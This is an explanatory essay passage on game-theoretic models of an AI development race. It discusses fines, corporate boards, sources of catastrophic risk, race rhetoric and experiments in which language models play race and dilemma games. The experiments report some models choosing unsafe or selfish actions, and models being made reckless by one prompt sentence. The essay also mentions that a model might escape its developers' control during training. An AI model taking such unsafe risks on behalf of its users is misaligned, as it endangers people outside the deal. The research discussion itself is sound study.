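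Some people would release the model if they trusted the figures. Others would object that a company may not risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. The objection can't be absolute, since airlines fly over houses without asking the people inside, and waiting would also lead to deaths. But it does suggest that the companies should not make the decision. Elected governments have a better claim to make it, though their voters do not include foreigners or future generations.

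### Aims that the payoffs take for granted

A payoff ranks outcomes by what a player wants, whether or not the player should want it. Game theorists can use a model to find the best strategy for a company that hopes to cure diseases or for one that hopes to dominate its rivals. They can reasonably defend this by pointing out that anyone who wants to restrain the second company needs to predict what it will do.

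The models also don't determine how countries should share the gains from cooperation. Suppose two countries get 5 each without an agreement. One treaty would give the larger country 90 and the smaller one 10, while another would give each of them 40. Both countries gain from either treaty, but the first produces more in total and the second is better for the smaller country. Game theory can help predict which treaty they will sign, but deciding which is fairer requires a moral judgment.

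Economists often assume that a single ranking of options shows what a person wants, what is good for them and what they will choose. *Rational Fools* (1977), by the economist Amartya Sen, argues that someone who really had only one ranking for all these purposes would be a bit of a fool.

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you miserable and you try to stop it for that reason, you are acting from sympathy. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. An AI researcher might act from commitment by resigning from a project she considers reckless, even though she loved the job and knows that somebody else will take it.

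One could say that a researcher who resigns must have preferred to, and give resignation a higher payoff. That keeps the mathematics intact, but if every choice counts as proof of a preference, the payoffs no longer explain the choice. The difference between distress and commitment also affects predictions. A researcher who is merely distressed by the project might stay for a large enough bonus or a more pleasant office, while one who has made a commitment might still leave.

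Commitment can even serve the players' own aims. Sen pointed out in the 1970s that two people in a prisoner's dilemma would do better if both acted as though they were in an assurance game. If the two developers treated a month of racing alone as worth 2 instead of 5, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and if both held back, each would get 3 instead of 1. A company might try to instill this preference by hiring people who would be ashamed to cheat.

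### When a fine replaces a duty

In a standard model, a fine lowers the payoff from breaking a rule and changes nothing else. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this assumption in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and teachers had to wait. Six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels for each delay of more than ten minutes, and late collections roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, lateness did not fall back to its earlier level.

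Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made the delay seem like a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that fits ordinary game theory. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and they learned from the small fine that the centre would do nothing worse.

A similar problem could arise if a government fined AI companies $1 million for skipping a safety test that delays a product by a month. Before the fine, the safety staff could say that the company must run the test. Afterwards, someone in the finance department could argue for skipping the test and paying the fine, because a month's sales are worth $100 million.

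This doesn't show that fines fail in general. The fine in Haifa was small, and companies are probably more used to comparing penalties with profits than parents are. A fine of $1 billion would change a company's calculation even if nobody there felt guilty. The lesson is to avoid small fines for serious breaches, and perhaps to add consequences that a company cannot buy its way out of, such as losing permission to train large models.

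### Companies and countries as single players

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats each firm as one player that maximises profit. Real companies have directors, investors and employees who disagree, and a group of sensible people may have no consistent aim at all. Suppose a board of three must choose between racing, slowing down and pausing:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
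|---|---|---|---|
| One who fears losing customers | Race | Slow down | Pause |
| One who wants a moderate course | Slow down | Pause | Race |
| One who thinks half-measures are useless | Pause | Race | Slow down |

On a three-member board, two members might prefer racing to slowing down, two prefer slowing down to pausing, and two prefer pausing to racing. No set of payoffs can describe such a board's preferences, because whatever the board chooses, a majority would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

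Disagreements inside a company can also determine what it does. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A model that treats OpenAI as a single player cannot represent this conflict.

Countries are even less like single players. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main plan for AI focuses on spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI, but the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build it. American companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls on advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, has called such controls misguided.

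Modellers can include some of the divisions within a government or company. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and with people at home whose support any agreement needs. Treating a company as one player is a fair approximation when its chief executive has firm control and the decision is quick.

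Treating a company as a single player works less well for secrecy. Suppose 500 employees know that their company is breaking an agreement to pause, and each has a 0.1% chance every month of telling an outsider. If they act independently, the chance that the secret lasts a year is about 0.2%. With 50 employees, it is 55%. Legal protection for whistleblowers could therefore partly substitute for inspectors, which a model of two single-player firms leaves out. Whistleblowing would be a weaker safeguard if AI took over more of the research, since fewer people would need to know.

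### Danger from building AI and danger from having it

Many inputs to these models are guesses, including the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main example. Changing one of these numbers may only change the size of the result, but a different assumption about where the danger comes from can reverse the advice.

Of the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* assumes that danger ends when development stops, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that it lasts until safety work catches up. Suppose the hazard is 20% a year and safety work needs two years to catch up. If both firms stop today, the chance of a disaster is zero under the first assumption and 33% under the second.

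The source of the danger also affects whether going slowly helps. Suppose a technology takes ten steps to complete and is safe once it is finished. Developers could take those steps over five years or over twenty:

| Source of the danger | Chance of disaster over five years | Chance of disaster over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Each step carries a 2% risk | 18% | 18% |
| Having the unfinished technology carries a 2% risk each year | 10% | 33% |
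| Each step carries a risk that starts at 2%, and safety work halves it every five years | 13% | 6% |

In the first case the pace makes no difference. In the second, developers should hurry through the dangerous period, or not enter it. In the third, they should slow down. A person who wants a pause and a person who wants to speed up might therefore share values and a fear of disaster.

Advanced AI probably involves all these dangers. Some come from building a model, which might escape its developers' control during training. Others come from having a finished model, since criminals might steal it and misuse it years later. There have been no such catastrophes so far, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how much of the risk comes from each source.

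One defence of the models is that people who argue about a pause without one have usually made the same assumption but haven't written it down. Fudenberg and Koh published two papers with opposite assumptions within two months, so anyone can compare them. Evidence about the source of the danger may also be easier to get than an overall probability. Companies could record, for example, how many of their serious near misses happened during training and how many after release.

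### What a name does to a game

People can play a game differently when only its name changes, although in theory the same rules and payoffs should lead to the same behaviour. Psychologists had American college students, and later Israeli pilots and their instructors, play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, telling some that it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game". The students cooperated about twice as often in the Community Game. People who tried to predict the players' choices expected the name to matter much less, and players' reputations for being cooperative did not predict their choices.

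A game's name could affect cooperation by changing what players want or what they expect of others. In another experiment, people cooperated more when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one player had a choice to make, and when one player moved after seeing the other's move. This suggests that the name mainly changed what players expected of each other. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes the same possibility, that people who cooperate if others do will respond to any hint about what others are likely to do.

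The effect is inconsistent. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions when a repeated game was called the Wall Street game, but the difference disappeared once the analysis took players' beliefs into account. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, found particularly low contributions in one version of the Community game, mainly because first movers gave less and the others followed them. Names seem to affect contributions through the expectations they create, which vary.

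### How talk of a race can start one

Politicians and executives often describe AI as a race between the United States and China. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Either, they argued, might encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely.

The assurance game shows how the story could produce the race. Suppose two governments each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a government that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice if the other government is more than 50% likely to do the same. If officials put the chance at 60%, they will hold back. If a year of speeches and advertisements lowers their estimate to 40%, they will race, even though neither government's aims have changed. The other government will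 then have good reason to race too, and the officials will take this as proof that they were right.

In a prisoner's dilemma, speeches about a race would make no difference, because both governments would race anyway. The argument that such rhetoric is dangerous therefore works only if at least some of the people involved would hold back once they trusted the other side.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that each country's investment in AI looks like aggression to the other, which responds by investing more, and that each round seems to confirm that the race is real. They also question whether there is a prize to win. Unlike the race to the Moon, AI has no clear end, and knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without revealing its methods, and DeepSeek had its own four months later.

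If a lead never lasts, being first is worth much less than in most of the models. Arbel and Tokson admit that AI able to improve itself could make a lead permanent, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that improvement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the possibility more seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in how much AI coding agents contribute to building AI. They nonetheless conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and advise the United States not to provoke it.

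Talk of a race can also be useful to the people who spread it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI companies invoke China to argue against regulation. Transformer gives many examples. In one policy submission, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Years earlier, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge secret project to build AGI. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

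A profitable claim can still be true. Chinese companies do compete with American ones, and some Chinese company leaders want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) locates the real race to AGI mostly among companies based in the United States. That race would be no less dangerous, but a government could slow it without a treaty.

When people who model AI races tell officials that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they imply that the other side will cheat. If the officials are in an assurance game instead, that description could do harm by discouraging cooperation. It would be safer to say which facts would make the situation one game or the other, and to call it a race only when at least one side is known to be racing.

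### Language models as players

Companies are starting to let AI agents make decisions, so some of the players in future games may not be people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The rules were the same as for the human players, and the maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds. It omits one Gemini model, whose results fell between those of the other two.

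| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models behaved very differently in ways these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% suggests that it was also nearly always safe at 60%. Two unsafe players do better than two safe ones only at the lowest risk, so Claude Opus 5 came close to choosing whatever was better for the pair.

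Against a rival that stays safe for nine rounds, a purely selfish player would have made at least one unsafe choice, because one is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, and it raises the player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99. Claude Opus 5 may have declined this opportunity or never noticed it, and its choices alone are not enough to tell which.

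Pham and colleagues tested how well a model understood the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may well do better, but one can't assume that a model that plays sensibly understands the game.

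The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing how cautious or bold the company's executive was. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised the share of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own willingness to gamble had not predicted how they raced.

### More games and more ways to describe them

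In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a much wider range of situations. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each structured as one of six simple games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. The models saw the stories without any numbers and scored a point each time they chose the action that gave the two players the highest total payoff.

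They did so in 61% of cases overall, 57% in assurance games and 47% in prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. The companies have since released newer models, so the size of the gap matters more than the ranking.

The models' results depended heavily on how Cobben and colleagues described a game. When they added the payoffs to the stories, the models' scores in the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game called chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they presented only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without a story, the models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time.

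A moral setting has the opposite effect. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave nine older language models a neutral version of two games and versions with an ethical choice. In one of the ethical versions, two AI companies decide whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. All nine language models cooperated more in the ethical versions, but the size of the increase varied. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, while Qwen-3-235B's rose only from 0% to 8%.

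Cobben and colleagues also tested five remedies on six of the models by adding a few lines to each story. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the average score from 62% to about 93%, though this may show only that models trained to follow instructions also follow recommendations. Binding contracts raised the average by just 3 points and did harm in chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer badly if neither does. Models that learned the other would give way often pressed ahead, and the share of collisions rose from 6% to 38%.

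This benchmark's scoring has the same weakness as the models that leave out the public. An action counts as "socially beneficial" if it is best for the two players, so two companies that hid a dangerous flaw could score full marks.

### Whether the theory carries over to AI

Some of the theory holds whether the players are people or programs. In the four-developer game, for example, contributing to the pot loses money in either case. An AI agent that faithfully pursues its company's profits will face the same incentives as the company.

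A payoff is supposed to rank outcomes by a player's own aims, and it is unclear whether current AI models have aims stable enough to rank anything. People are inconsistent too, as the Wall Street Game showed. The difference is one of degree, but a shift of 98 percentage points from one sentence about an executive is large.

Copies of the same AI model pose a more unusual problem. Two copies with the same instructions are likely to choose alike, whereas the test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's choice and keeps the other's fixed. In the earlier example, two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a developer gets 5 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Suppose both leave the decision to copies of one model, which make the same choice with probability *q*. A developer whose copy holds back then gets 3 × *q* on average, and one whose copy races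 gets *q* + 5 × (1 − *q*). Holding back does better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to hold back. Some say that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so racing still brings 2 more or 1 more whatever the other does. Others say that a model should choose the action it would be glad to learn it had chosen. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma contains the same puzzle for people who expect to think alike. The puzzle rarely matters in practice for people, since few have a double, but it can matter more for AI models because thousands of copies of one model can be at work on the same day.

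Similarity would not always help. Copies may all make the same mistake, and the similarity may be lost if one company switches to a different model. Cobben and colleagues found that scores fell by 6 points on average when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

Moral responsibility is easier to assign, because a company that uses a model to decide how much risk to take has chosen the model and written its instructions. If one sentence in those instructions can make a cautious model reckless, the people who wrote that sentence should be held responsible for what the model does.
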